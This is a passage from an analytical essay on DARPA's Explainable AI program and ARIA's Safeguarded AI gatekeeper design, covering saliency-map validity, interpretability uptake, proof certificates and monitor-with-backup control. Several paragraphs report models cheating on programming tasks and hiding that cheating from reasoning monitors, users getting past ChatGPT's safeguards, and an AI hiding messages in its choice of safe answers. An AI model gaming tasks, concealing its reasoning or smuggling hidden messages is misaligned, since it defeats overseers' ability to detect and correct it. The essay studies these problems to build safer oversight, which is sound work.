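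*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) followed up on this. The researchers wanted the model to learn partly from rules, as human drivers do. Their system learns to describe what it sees in a sentence, predict a suitable response, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and control the vehicle. The sentence serves as an explanation for the passenger, and human advice during training can correct it. In the supplement, Kim and colleagues report that the model generally predicted the controls better than earlier models, and describe further tests in a driving simulator and with human evaluators.

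Turek concludes that advice raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did, and that it improved safety. The gain in trust is hard to interpret by itself. People may trust a car more because they can correct it or because they like being asked for their opinion, and only the first is a good reason for trust. The better control predictions make the first reason more plausible, but they were judged by their agreement with recorded driving, which doesn't show that the car has fewer accidents.

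### How such studies mislead

User studies cannot detect an explanation that looks right but has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real relationship between images and labels to learn.

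Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that Raytheon BBN's team used. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced similar maps even when the later layers were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any learning. An outline of a woodpecker looks like a sensible reason for the answer "woodpecker", so users would probably rate such a map highly whether or not the network worked.

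The choice of participants can also make results misleading. DARPA's intended user was an analyst or operator who depends on the system, but about 85 percent of the participants took part unsupervised. A crowd worker who spends a few minutes on unfamiliar pictures has less knowledge than an analyst to check an explanation against, and faces no consequences for accepting a bad one. Crowd workers are cheap enough to make large experiments possible, and the Oregon State researchers deliberately chose people who knew strategy games. But researchers can only guess from either group's results how analysts would behave.

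Explainable AI research outside DARPA has done little better. MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers complain that the field claims to support human decisions but lacks human validation. The seminar report *Explainability in Focus* summarizes a talk by Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow titled "Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?" She recalled that the 2016 vision was for explanations to increase understanding and help users who know little about AI to trust it appropriately.

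XAI's results are hard to compare because the program dropped its common test problems, which DARPA had once hoped might grow into an open international competition. Oregon State counted the flaws that people found in a game, Rutgers tested radiologists' predictions of an algorithm, and Berkeley asked people how much they trusted a car. These results can't be used to rank the methods, so outside developers had no common score to help them choose one.

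### What later experiments found

Researchers have since run many experiments comparing AI advice with and without explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled such experiments. People given explained AI advice performed better than people without AI, but not detectably better than people given only the AI's prediction. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations made no significant difference.

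People and AI do work well together in some cases, despite the average result. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants received advice from an AI that was 58 percent accurate, and every group was more accurate than the AI. The group without explanations beat it by an estimated 8.6 points (the middle of the published interval). The groups that saw either the important features or similar examples beat it by about 7 points, and the group that saw both beat it by about 5. The intervals overlap widely, so this does not prove that explanations did harm, but it is no evidence that more explanation is better.

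Two recent experiments suggest that other kinds of help may be more effective than explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 people made judgments with advice from an AI that gave its confidence but no explanation. For four of the five groups, the AI was right 66 percent of the time, but how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied by group. People became more accurate as the confidence became more informative, and these groups' final accuracy ranged from 67 to 78 percent. The fifth group also reached 78 percent, although its AI was right only 55 percent of the time. With 21 to 23 people per group, these figures are rough, but they suggest that knowing when to doubt an AI can make up for a good deal of inaccuracy.

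The other experiment removes advice altogether. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Across 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, the rule was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 conditions. It did worse on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, so the second person's decision was little better than chance. The rule is therefore a serious and inexpensive alternative to explained advice wherever people have some skill at the task.

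Detecting deception is also the task where explanations seem to help most. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments, and in the one on deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This agrees with the XAI teams' finding that the task has to be hard enough for explanations to help.

The same work offers a way to tell whether an explanation is bad or people are using it badly. The researchers describe the decision as a formal problem, with the possible states of the world, the signals the user sees, the actions available to her and the payoff of each. They then estimate how well an ideal user could do with and without the explanation, and compare this with how well real users do. By this measure, an explanation has value only if it can change the best action. Suppose the analyst should report any clip that has more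 than a 50 percent chance of mattering, and the software gives this one 80 percent. An explanation that could only move her estimate to somewhere between 70 and 90 percent has no value for this decision, even if she enjoys reading it. In the two experiments the researchers reanalyzed, explanations that helped users draw on the information in the text itself could have raised accuracy by roughly 10 and 15 percent over the AI's prediction alone.

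### What a program should measure

A program meant to make AI systems safer should test an explanation on the model before testing it on people. One easy test is to scramble the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't reflect what the model learned, so there is no reason to run a user study on it.

The user study should report results for cases the AI got wrong separately from those it got right, because a large drop in missed errors may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a user catches one of its five errors. If an explanation helps her catch two, her overall accuracy rises only from 96 to 97 percent, but the number of errors that get through falls by a quarter. The study should also count the correct answers she wrongly rejects, since an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would also lead them to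 catch more errors.

Whether an explanation helps people find a system's faults is more relevant to safety than whether it makes them like or trust the system. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that measures of trust do not show how far an explanation helps a person control the AI. Oregon State's test with ten known flaws comes much closer to measuring this, and the program's *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019) had already called bug detection a promising task for evaluation. A funder could plant flaws in every team's system, have people from the office meant to use it search for them, and measure recall and precision on the same scale.

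Correctability should be a main measure, because a flaw that people can find but not fix stays in the system. After users find the faults, the team should repair the model and the evaluator should run it on new data to see whether it fails less often. Ribeiro and colleagues did this on a small scale with their newsgroup classifier.

Each comparison should also include groups that DARPA's four conditions left out, especially people working without AI and people who see the AI's confidence but no explanation. If a confidence score helps people as much as an explanation does, a program has little reason to pay for anything more elaborate. Satisfaction ratings are still worth collecting, because operators will ignore a tool they find tiresome, but no team should pass a milestone based on them.

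## Judging uptake: what became of Explainable AI in mainstream deep learning

XAI's user studies could not show whether anyone would use the program's results after DARPA's funding ended in 2021. Finding out requires tracing what happened to each result afterward and asking what would have happened without the program.

### How to trace uptake

Dates are the easiest to check, since a method that existed before the program cannot have come from it. Funding is also fairly easy, because researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper. It is harder to find out whether later work depends on a result or only mentions it. Influence on research also has to be judged separately from influence on regulation and model design, because a method can appear in hundreds of papers without changing any product.

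Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) show in *From Insights to Actions* why citations alone mislead. They studied research on the inner workings of language-processing systems, known as interpretability, regardless of who funded it. They built a network of 185,384 papers from those published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus everything those papers cited and everything that cited them. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation, and most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield.

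Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability. Most thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower but still possible without this research. Of the five areas the survey asked about, respondents thought interpretability research mattered least to the engineering of large language models, where 31 percent called it unimportant. The most influential papers from outside the subfield cited interpretability findings but were not driven by them, according to the team's reading. The survey respondents were volunteers, and people who dislike interpretability may not have taken part, so its true influence on engineering could be lower than the survey suggests.

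### The toolkit

The XAI Toolkit is the easiest result to track, because software leaves a record of updates and downloads. Kitware, an American software company, spent a year creating the first version. It still maintains the main component, xaitk-saliency, a package that produces saliency maps. Kitware reported that the package won an honorable mention in a 2021 competition for users of PyTorch, a major deep learning framework.

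Kitware's *Release Notes* list 19 versions up to 0.13.0, and Anaconda, which distributes Python software, offered version 0.14.2 in 2026. Few research projects are maintained this steadily five years after their program ends.

The download counts are less encouraging. According to Anaconda's *xaitk-saliency* page in 2025, the 12 files of version 0.14.1 had about 570 downloads in total after three weeks. The Linux files that Kitware had uploaded 19 hours earlier had 74 to 76 downloads each, almost as many as the 77 to 83 for the Linux files that replaced them. People choosing the tool for themselves would mostly have taken the newer version, so many of these downloads probably came from automated systems that copy or test every new file.

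A related package, *xaitk-jatic*, connects the toolkit to a Pentagon testing program. Its Anaconda page shows 67,300 total downloads but none in the last six months, so either its use has stopped or one of the counters is wrong. People can also get the software elsewhere, and neither page identifies the users.

The toolkit's clearest customer is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to supply the military with software for testing AI models (Kitware, *CDAO JATIC*, 2024). In November 2024, Kitware won a one-year, $2.2 million contract for the second phase, covering both the XAI Toolkit and another toolkit that tests how well vision models handle changes in their input. One purpose of the contract was to increase adoption across the Defense Department, so wide use was still a goal three years after XAI ended.

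This is a successful transition in DARPA's sense, because another office took over the cost. It is weaker evidence of uptake, because that office pays the toolkit's own developer to keep working on it. The website of the Pentagon's test office also has an entry on the program, the Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), but it names no user and describes what the program "aims to create" a year after the program ended.

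The surviving software covers only a small part of what DARPA paid for. It handles images, and the documentation for xaitk-saliency prioritizes black-box methods because testers may not have access to a model's internals. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, presents the package as an aid to verifying and validating models.

### Heat maps that outlived the program

Of the methods XAI paid for, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) is among the easiest to find in current research. *RISE* (2018) acknowledges partial support from the program. To explain an image classifier's answer, RISE makes thousands of copies of the image, hides a different random part of each and runs the model on all of them. In simplified form, the importance of a pixel p is

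S(p) = [ Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(p) ] ÷ [ Σ Mᵢ(p) ]

Mᵢ is a mask that equals 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, x ⊙ Mᵢ is the masked image, and f is the probability the model assigns to the label. S(p) is therefore the model's average confidence over the copies in which p is visible.

In the truck video, the software gave the full frame 0.90, the frame without the road 0.30, and the frame without the crates 0.80. If every combination of patches is equally likely, the road's importance is the average of 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.85. The crates get the average of 0.90 and 0.30, which is 0.60. Unlike LIME, RISE needs no second model, but a real image needs thousands of masks, and each one requires a full run of the network.

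*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for systems that find objects in images, still covers RISE. So does *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review for people who use AI to study tissue samples. The review also describes a version of RISE for vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind today's language models to images. This version hides some of the small pieces into which a transformer divides its input, instead of hiding pixels. The review recommends validating such variants systematically before relying on them.

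Publication dates help separate the program's results from earlier methods its teams used. For example, one XAI team used the saliency method Grad-CAM, but *Grad-CAM* came out in October 2016, seven months before the XAI teams started work.

Grad-CAM's inventors also showed how a heat map can lead to changes in a model without changing its design. They had trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then balanced the pictures and retrained the network. The new version did well on a balanced test and relied on features such as white coats and stethoscopes. A company that did the same today would probably leave no public trace, so the published record may understate how often explanation tools improve models.

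### From labeled image units to language models

The clearest connection between XAI and research on language models starts with network dissection, a method for finding out what the individual units of an image network respond to. Researchers run the network on pictures in which people have labeled the objects, parts, textures and colors. They mark the region where a unit is most active and compare it with each labeled region:

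overlap = area that both regions cover ÷ area that at least one covers

If the unit's region covers 100 squares, the wheel covers 140 and they share 60, the overlap is 60 ÷ 180, or 0.33. The unit gets the label "wheel" if this score is above a set threshold and no other concept scores higher. People would sometimes choose a different label. In one network, people thought a unit detected windows, while the algorithm labeled it "chequered".

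*Network Dissection* (2017) contained practical advice for developers who wanted readable networks. When the researchers simplified one network's final layers and widened the layer before them from 256 units to 768, many more units detected recognizable things, and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but significantly reduced the number of units with a clear meaning.

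The researchers published the first Network Dissection paper in April 2017, before the XAI teams started, and thanked other funders. They acknowledged XAI funding in the follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (November 2017), so DARPA paid to extend an existing idea. The follow-up showed that individual units are much easier to interpret than one would expect of arbitrary combinations of units.

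The same DARPA contract later supported *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). David Bau, who helped invent network dissection, also worked on this paper. The researchers wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They corrupted the model's internal representation of the name "Space Needle" until it stopped answering "Seattle", then restored internal values a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. They then changed weights at that location to make the model state a different fact.

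This is good evidence that XAI money reached research on the current paradigm. But another DARPA program and an AI alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy also supported the work, so nobody can say whether it would have happened without XAI.

### What leading laboratories do now

The companies that build the leading models now do much of the best-known interpretability research themselves, mostly to find out what their own models are doing. Much of it tries to read a trained network's internal features. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so labeling them one by one works poorly. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity x of a layer as a combination of a few entries dᵢ from a very large dictionary. The training minimizes

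‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the strength of each entry. Like CORELS and LIME, the method adds an error to a penalty for complexity. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found millions of such features in one of its models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. In 2025 they traced how features combine over several steps, for example when a model gets from Dallas to Texas to the state capital, Austin.

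Laboratories also monitor the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. A second model can read it for signs of cheating. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that this caught far more cheating on programming tasks than watching the model's actions alone. When they trained the model not to write about cheating, it often went on cheating without mentioning it. That July, researchers from several leading companies urged developers to consider how their training choices affect whether people can still read a model's reasoning. This is probably the closest that interpretability has come to influencing how companies train their leading models.

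Monitoring of this kind has no visible connection to XAI, because it relies on models that write out long reasoning, which appeared after the program ended. Reading features is loosely connected to XAI, since it shares with network dissection the idea of naming a part of the network after whatever activates it. But Anthropic's approach grew mainly out of work by Chris Olah and his colleagues at Google and OpenAI, who would probably have arrived at it without DARPA.

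No leading developer is publicly known to have changed the design of its main models because of XAI. In 2025, OpenAI researchers experimented with a more readable design by training small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow. These research models were far less capable than the company's products.

The program's influence on regulation is just as hard to establish. Four months before DARPA's call, the European Union adopted its data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but does not prescribe a method. XAI may have made officials more familiar with the idea, but neither law requires anything the program built.

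### Why so little reached model design

The simplest reason is that most of XAI's work could not have changed model design. RISE, for example, only needs a model's outputs, so every developer could have adopted it and kept building the same networks. This cannot be the only reason, because some teams, such as UT Dallas, did build other kinds of model, and the leading developers did not adopt those either.

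These designs did little to help developers sell products or beat competitors. In its call, DARPA asked teams to improve explainability "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". Such a design gives a company no competitive advantage unless customers also want the explanations, and in later experiments, adding explanations to an AI's predictions did little to improve people's results. Similarly, developers of image networks kept using batch normalization for years even though it made their networks harder to interpret.

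Companies do pay for interpretability when it helps answer a question they have, such as whether a model is cheating. The evidence therefore suggests that XAI mostly left designs unchanged and gave developers little reason to want the few new ones, though it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Nobody offered the leading developers a readable model that was as capable as theirs and no more expensive, so it is unknown whether they would have refused one.

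The fact that XAI ended in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, explains less about its uptake than it seems to. In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had faded into "a distant curiosity". They had in mind people puzzled by a recommendation and hardly considered laboratories worried about their own models. A year later, the GPT research listed funding from XAI alongside a grant for AI alignment, a field that exists largely because of the danger Gunning and colleagues had set aside.

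The timing helps explain why the toolkit covers only images. But image networks were dominant while XAI was running, and their developers did not redesign them either. The GPT research also shows that ideas from the program could move to language models quite quickly.

DARPA's focus on end users probably limited uptake too. Its call required every team to build a model and an interface together, for users such as analysts or test operators. A developer who wanted only the method would have had to separate it from the rest of the system. RISE and network dissection, which spread further, work without such an interface. But these are only two examples, and they may have spread because they are simple.

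The lack of a committed adopter is closely related, because DARPA built for military users without naming an office that would adopt the tools. This is a more plausible explanation for the toolkit's slow progress inside the Pentagon than for its lack of effect on model design, since a military office that adopted the toolkit in 2021 would still have had no say in how companies train language models. Both choices came from the same plan, so one program is not enough to tell which did more harm.

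A shared benchmark could have increased uptake, but only if it gave model builders something to compete on. The RISE researchers already had automated scores, which test how much a model's confidence depends on the pixels that an explanation marks as important. But these scores rank explanations of a finished model, so they give model builders no such incentive. DARPA's original plan for common test problems was more promising because it would have scored accuracy as well as explanations. Some of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents also saw a lack of standardized methods. DARPA dropped its plan before anyone could see whether outside developers would take an interest in the results.

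XAI ran only once, at one budget, so there is little evidence about whether ten times the money would have made a difference. Useful methods such as RISE and network dissection spread without large sums. Money might have mattered more for readable models, which need expensive training runs to compete with the leading ones.

Researchers could now collect evidence to separate some of these explanations. Papers name the contracts that funded them, so someone could gather all the XAI papers and match each with a paper on the same topic, from the same year, without DARPA money. The citation database that Mosbach and colleagues used records whether a later paper uses a method, compares results with it or only mentions it as background. If XAI papers about operators' interfaces had much less uptake than their matches, and XAI papers about methods did not, the focus on end users would be a better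 explanation than the budget or the timing.

Interviews with people who built leading models between 2017 and 2021 would help with the rest. They could say which XAI tools they tried and why they stopped using them. If most had never heard of the tools, the handover was more at fault than the tools themselves. A funder could also test developers' motives directly, at greater expense, by training a readable model that matches an opaque one in cost and accuracy and seeing whether any company uses it. If none did, low scores could not be the reason.

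### Was the program a catalyst?

Gunning and colleagues claim more modestly that XAI "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research on explanation inside and outside the program. Much of the record is consistent with this. XAI paid for RISE and for extending network dissection, and it supported Bau's work as he moved from image networks to language models. It also brought psychologists into a field that had mostly tested explanations on its own researchers. The program's retrospective had about 121 citations by 2025, which is respectable for an article of that kind, though people who cite it may only want an example of government interest.

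But the claim comes from the people who ran the program, and they don't compare the results with what would have happened without it. LIME, Grad-CAM and network dissection all came out before the XAI teams began work, so the field was already growing. It also kept growing after DARPA's funding ended in 2021. Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability papers at the two language conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023.

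The claim that XAI was a catalyst is plausible in the sense that a catalyst speeds up something that would happen anyway, especially for heat maps and labeled units in image networks. The matched comparison could also help show whether the effect was large. If XAI was a major cause of the field's growth, research on images and game-playing agents, where DARPA put most of its money, should have grown faster during the program than research on language models, where it put little.

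## Specifying a guarantee that can be checked: the first design of Safeguarded AI

Unlike Explainable AI, ARIA's first plan for Safeguarded AI did not require anyone to understand the model, because a gatekeeper would block any output that lacked a checked proof of safety. ARIA published the plan in February 2024 as a "programme thesis" by David Dalrymple, the Programme Director. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the wider family of methods that the plan belongs to. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

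### Why ARIA wanted more than tests

Developers of leading models mostly rely on tests. They ask a model a long list of questions to estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can. ARIA objects that a test can reveal a problem, but passing it is weak evidence of safety because users will try things the testers did not. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

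Testing also relies on future conditions resembling those of the test. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. Those drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

ARIA wanted a statement of this form instead:

for every starting condition C in a set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p

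The set I can be infinite, so nobody could test every member, but a proof can cover all of them. Engineers in other fields already work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of bridges later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Bridge engineers can do this because they have a good mathematical description of steel and loads, whereas somebody still has to write the equivalent description for an AI system.

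### The world model

A world model is a mathematical description of a system's environment, used to predict the effects of the system's actions. Without one, a proof can only relate the system's outputs to its inputs. For example, engineers could prove that a grid controller never orders a power station to exceed its rated output, but to prove that its orders never cause a blackout, they would also need a model of the rest of the grid.

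Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose inner workings people can't interpret. At level 3, experts have audited every part of a probabilistic causal model, which machine learning may have helped to write. At level 4, the model has been proved to be a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the safety requirement has to hold in every possible world.

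ARIA wanted a modeling language that could express two kinds of uncertainty. The first can be given a probability, such as a one percent chance that a power station breaks down this week. The second, called Knightian uncertainty, applies when nobody can justify a probability. The model then contains only a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way. A readable and accurate model of human behavior would itself amount to a human-level AI, but a model of the power grid needs only the range of ways households might use their kettles and heaters.

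Engineers can write such models by hand for an aircraft's controls. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as short programs, which experts would then read and correct.

### The safety specification

A safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. In words, ARIA's sample specification is

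P(the controller's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 0.0001

Comparing the controller with doing nothing avoids counting accidents against it that would have happened anyway, but it also permits neglect. A grid controller that failed to prevent an avoidable power cut at a hospital would still satisfy the sample specification, because the patients would have come to the same harm if it had done nothing. Someone would have to add a requirement to keep the hospital supplied, and ARIA did plan separate specifications for success at the task.

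Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. At level 2, people write the rules in ordinary language and an opaque AI system interprets them. At level 3, experts write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define, such as a robot staying out of a marked area. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, which would capture everything people want in every situation.

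Intermediate levels are risky because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Customer complaints are a reasonable sign of a badly run grid, but a controller that had to keep complaints low could do so by cutting off districts where few people complain. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing afterward. This rules out a reward that can grow forever.

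### The verifier and its certificates

The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing near the bottom. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read.

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. In a later revision of its first thesis, ARIA nevertheless accepted levels 7 to 9. This was a concession, because a level 7 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but in practice it has to be stopped, and whoever stops it does not know how much it has missed.

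For the higher levels, ARIA relied on proof certificates. A proof certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and a valid one establishes that a property holds. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, a powerful AI system can search for a safety proof by any method, and nobody has to trust the system, because a small program checks the result. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. ARIA also wanted a proof that the checker itself is correct.

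### From an expert's description to a working controller

ARIA planned to start from a leading AI model and adapt copies of it for different jobs. Some copies would help experts write the world model by extracting equations from scientific papers or proposing changes that fit new data. Another would discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and turn their conclusions into a draft specification. Every change would go into a shared record, like those programmers keep for code, and people would review it before it took effect. ARIA wanted to keep these models at roughly human level so that people could judge their suggestions.

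Further copies would train a controller, the system that makes the decisions, and search for a proof that it meets the specification. These copies could be far more capable than people, since the checker would accept only a valid certificate. If the search found conditions in which the controller broke the specification, ARIA suggested adding them to the training examples and trying again. A controller with a valid certificate could go into use if representatives of the people affected decided that its benefits exceeded its risks.

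After that, a monitor would compare measurements from the real system with the world model's predictions. If they disagreed, a backup controller would take over. It would be cruder than the main controller and would only bring the system to a safe state and keep it there. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that simply switching off the main controller can be dangerous, for example in a moving car.

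ARIA describes one way of doing this, the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that the backup could still very likely bring the system to safety afterward. If the check fails or takes too long, the action does not go ahead and the backup takes over at once. This works because the previous check showed that the backup could recover from the current state. So the verifier only has to check a short time ahead, however long the system runs.

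### A worked example: power stations in reserve

One use ARIA proposed was balancing an electricity grid. Suppose an AI controller in a much simplified grid keeps spare power stations in reserve and acts every five minutes. The only unsafe state is a blackout, which happens if the reserve falls to zero. In the world model, each step has a 1 in 11 chance that the reserve shrinks by one station, because of a breakdown or a rise in demand. Otherwise the controller adds one. The grid starts with three stations in reserve, and the specification requires that the chance of ever running out be at most 0.001.

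The certificate is a function V that gives each state a danger score. Here V = 0.1ᵏ, where k is the number of stations in reserve, so V is 0.001 with three stations, 0.1 with one and 1 with none. The checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and that it does not rise on average from one step to the next. The first two are obvious. With three stations in reserve, the average value of V after the next step is

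1/11 × 0.01 + 10/11 × 0.0001 = 0.001

which is the value it already has. The same is true for any other reserve above zero. Losing a station multiplies V by 10 and gaining one divides it by 10, so the average is V × (10/11 + 1/11) = V.

These conditions limit the risk of a blackout. If the grid were run a huge number of times, and each run stopped if the reserve reached zero, the average of V over all the runs would start at 0.001 and could not rise. Let p be the share of runs that have stopped by some later time. V is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the rest, so the average is at least p, and p is therefore at most 0.001. Since this holds at every later time, the chance of ever running out is at most 0.001.

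Mathematicians call a quantity like V, which does not rise on average, a supermartingale, and ARIA wanted to support certificates based on supermartingales, among others. Testers would need about 3,000 runs without a blackout to be 95 percent confident of the same limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of a blackout, and no test can run forever.

Now suppose the model is slightly wrong. It lets the controller add stations without limit, but the real grid has only five to spare. When all five are in reserve, the controller cannot add a sixth, so the reserve either stays the same or shrinks. V is then 0.00001, and its average after the next step is

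10/11 × 0.00001 + 1/11 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000018

So V can now rise on average, though by less than 0.00001 a step. These small rises add up, and over 1,000 steps they come to at most 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. The average of V is then at most 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and by the same argument as before, so is the chance of a blackout. In general,

chance of failure within n steps ≤ V at the start + n × c

where c is the most that V can rise on average in one step.

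A thousand steps take about three and a half days, and in that time an error that looks negligible makes the bound 11 times worse. After 99,900 steps, or just under a year, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. The real risk grows too. A grid with only five spare stations will lose all of them if it runs long enough, so the original guarantee about "ever" running out held only in the model, not for the real grid.

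Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule. If a system is proven safe in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the real system stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.00001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.990, so the model's errors alone allow a risk of up to about one percent. They therefore suggest approving a system only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

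The reserve would probably reach five within the first hour, and the monitor would detect that the sixth station never arrived. The backup controller could then signal some factories to use less power while engineers corrected the model.

### What the design changes about AI

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the core AI in the gatekeeper design, the most capable part of the system, can remain uninterpretable because the guarantee depends on the world model and the verifier. A developer could therefore use today's large pretrained networks. In ARIA's plan, the final controller would be a modified copy of such a network, trained and perhaps trimmed down to make proofs about it easier, but nobody would need to interpret it.

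They give a reason to expect this to be easier than making the AI itself readable. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Likewise, a description of a power grid may be simpler than a good strategy for running one. They admit that this is an empirical question and the answer may differ from one field to another.

The design changes the system around the model. The AI no longer acts on the world directly, and its owners have to write down what they assume and what they will accept, in a form that a regulator or a rival can examine. Two governments that do not trust each other could check the same certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that much of the work has to be done only once, because a specification and a set of proof tools can be reused for many later systems, whereas testers have to start again with each new model.

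The design does not change what the AI is trying to do, so an AI with bad aims could still look for ways to cause harm that the specification permits. It might hide a message in its choice among several safe answers. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) proposes requiring proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. That works for some mathematical problems, but a grid usually has many safe schedules. For such cases, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

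### The difficulty of modeling the world

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, was answering several critics. One was Andrew Dickson, whose essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the most detailed criticism of the approach. Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a system meets a written specification. Dickson doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most.

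His example, from the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, is an AI system that screens DNA sequences and refuses to make dangerous ones. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the body. In 2022, scientists simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need data on the body's starting state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, says that a similar proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

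Ammann replies that a world model can be vague as long as it errs on the safe side. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough, if nothing dangerous happens below 50. For a virus, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone, and there is no need to simulate a body. She admits that this check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

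Another co-author, Steve Omohundro, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's post. He says that when he and Max Tegmark proposed verified DNA machines, they meant machines that would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

Omohundro's answer is more convincing, because engineers could plausibly prove that a machine follows a list. But the biologists on the board would decide what is safe, and the proof would only show that the machine follows their decisions. Ammann's test is more ambitious but leaves more gaps, since some DNA codes for toxins that can harm people without infecting them. Both proposals make the problem manageable by limiting what the AI can do.

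Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. People fear that a powerful AI could carry out complicated plans in the real world, and an AI that could do this reliably would have to predict the world well. This argument does not show that people could read such a model, or that they would have one before the dangerous AI arrived. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes have to be less accurate to remain readable.

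### What specifications leave out

Even with a perfect proof that it will almost never cause a blackout, ARIA's grid controller could burn far more coal than necessary if nobody wrote a rule about coal. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this problem gets worse as a system's task becomes more open-ended. To specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, one would need to define harm and predict what each user will do with the advice.

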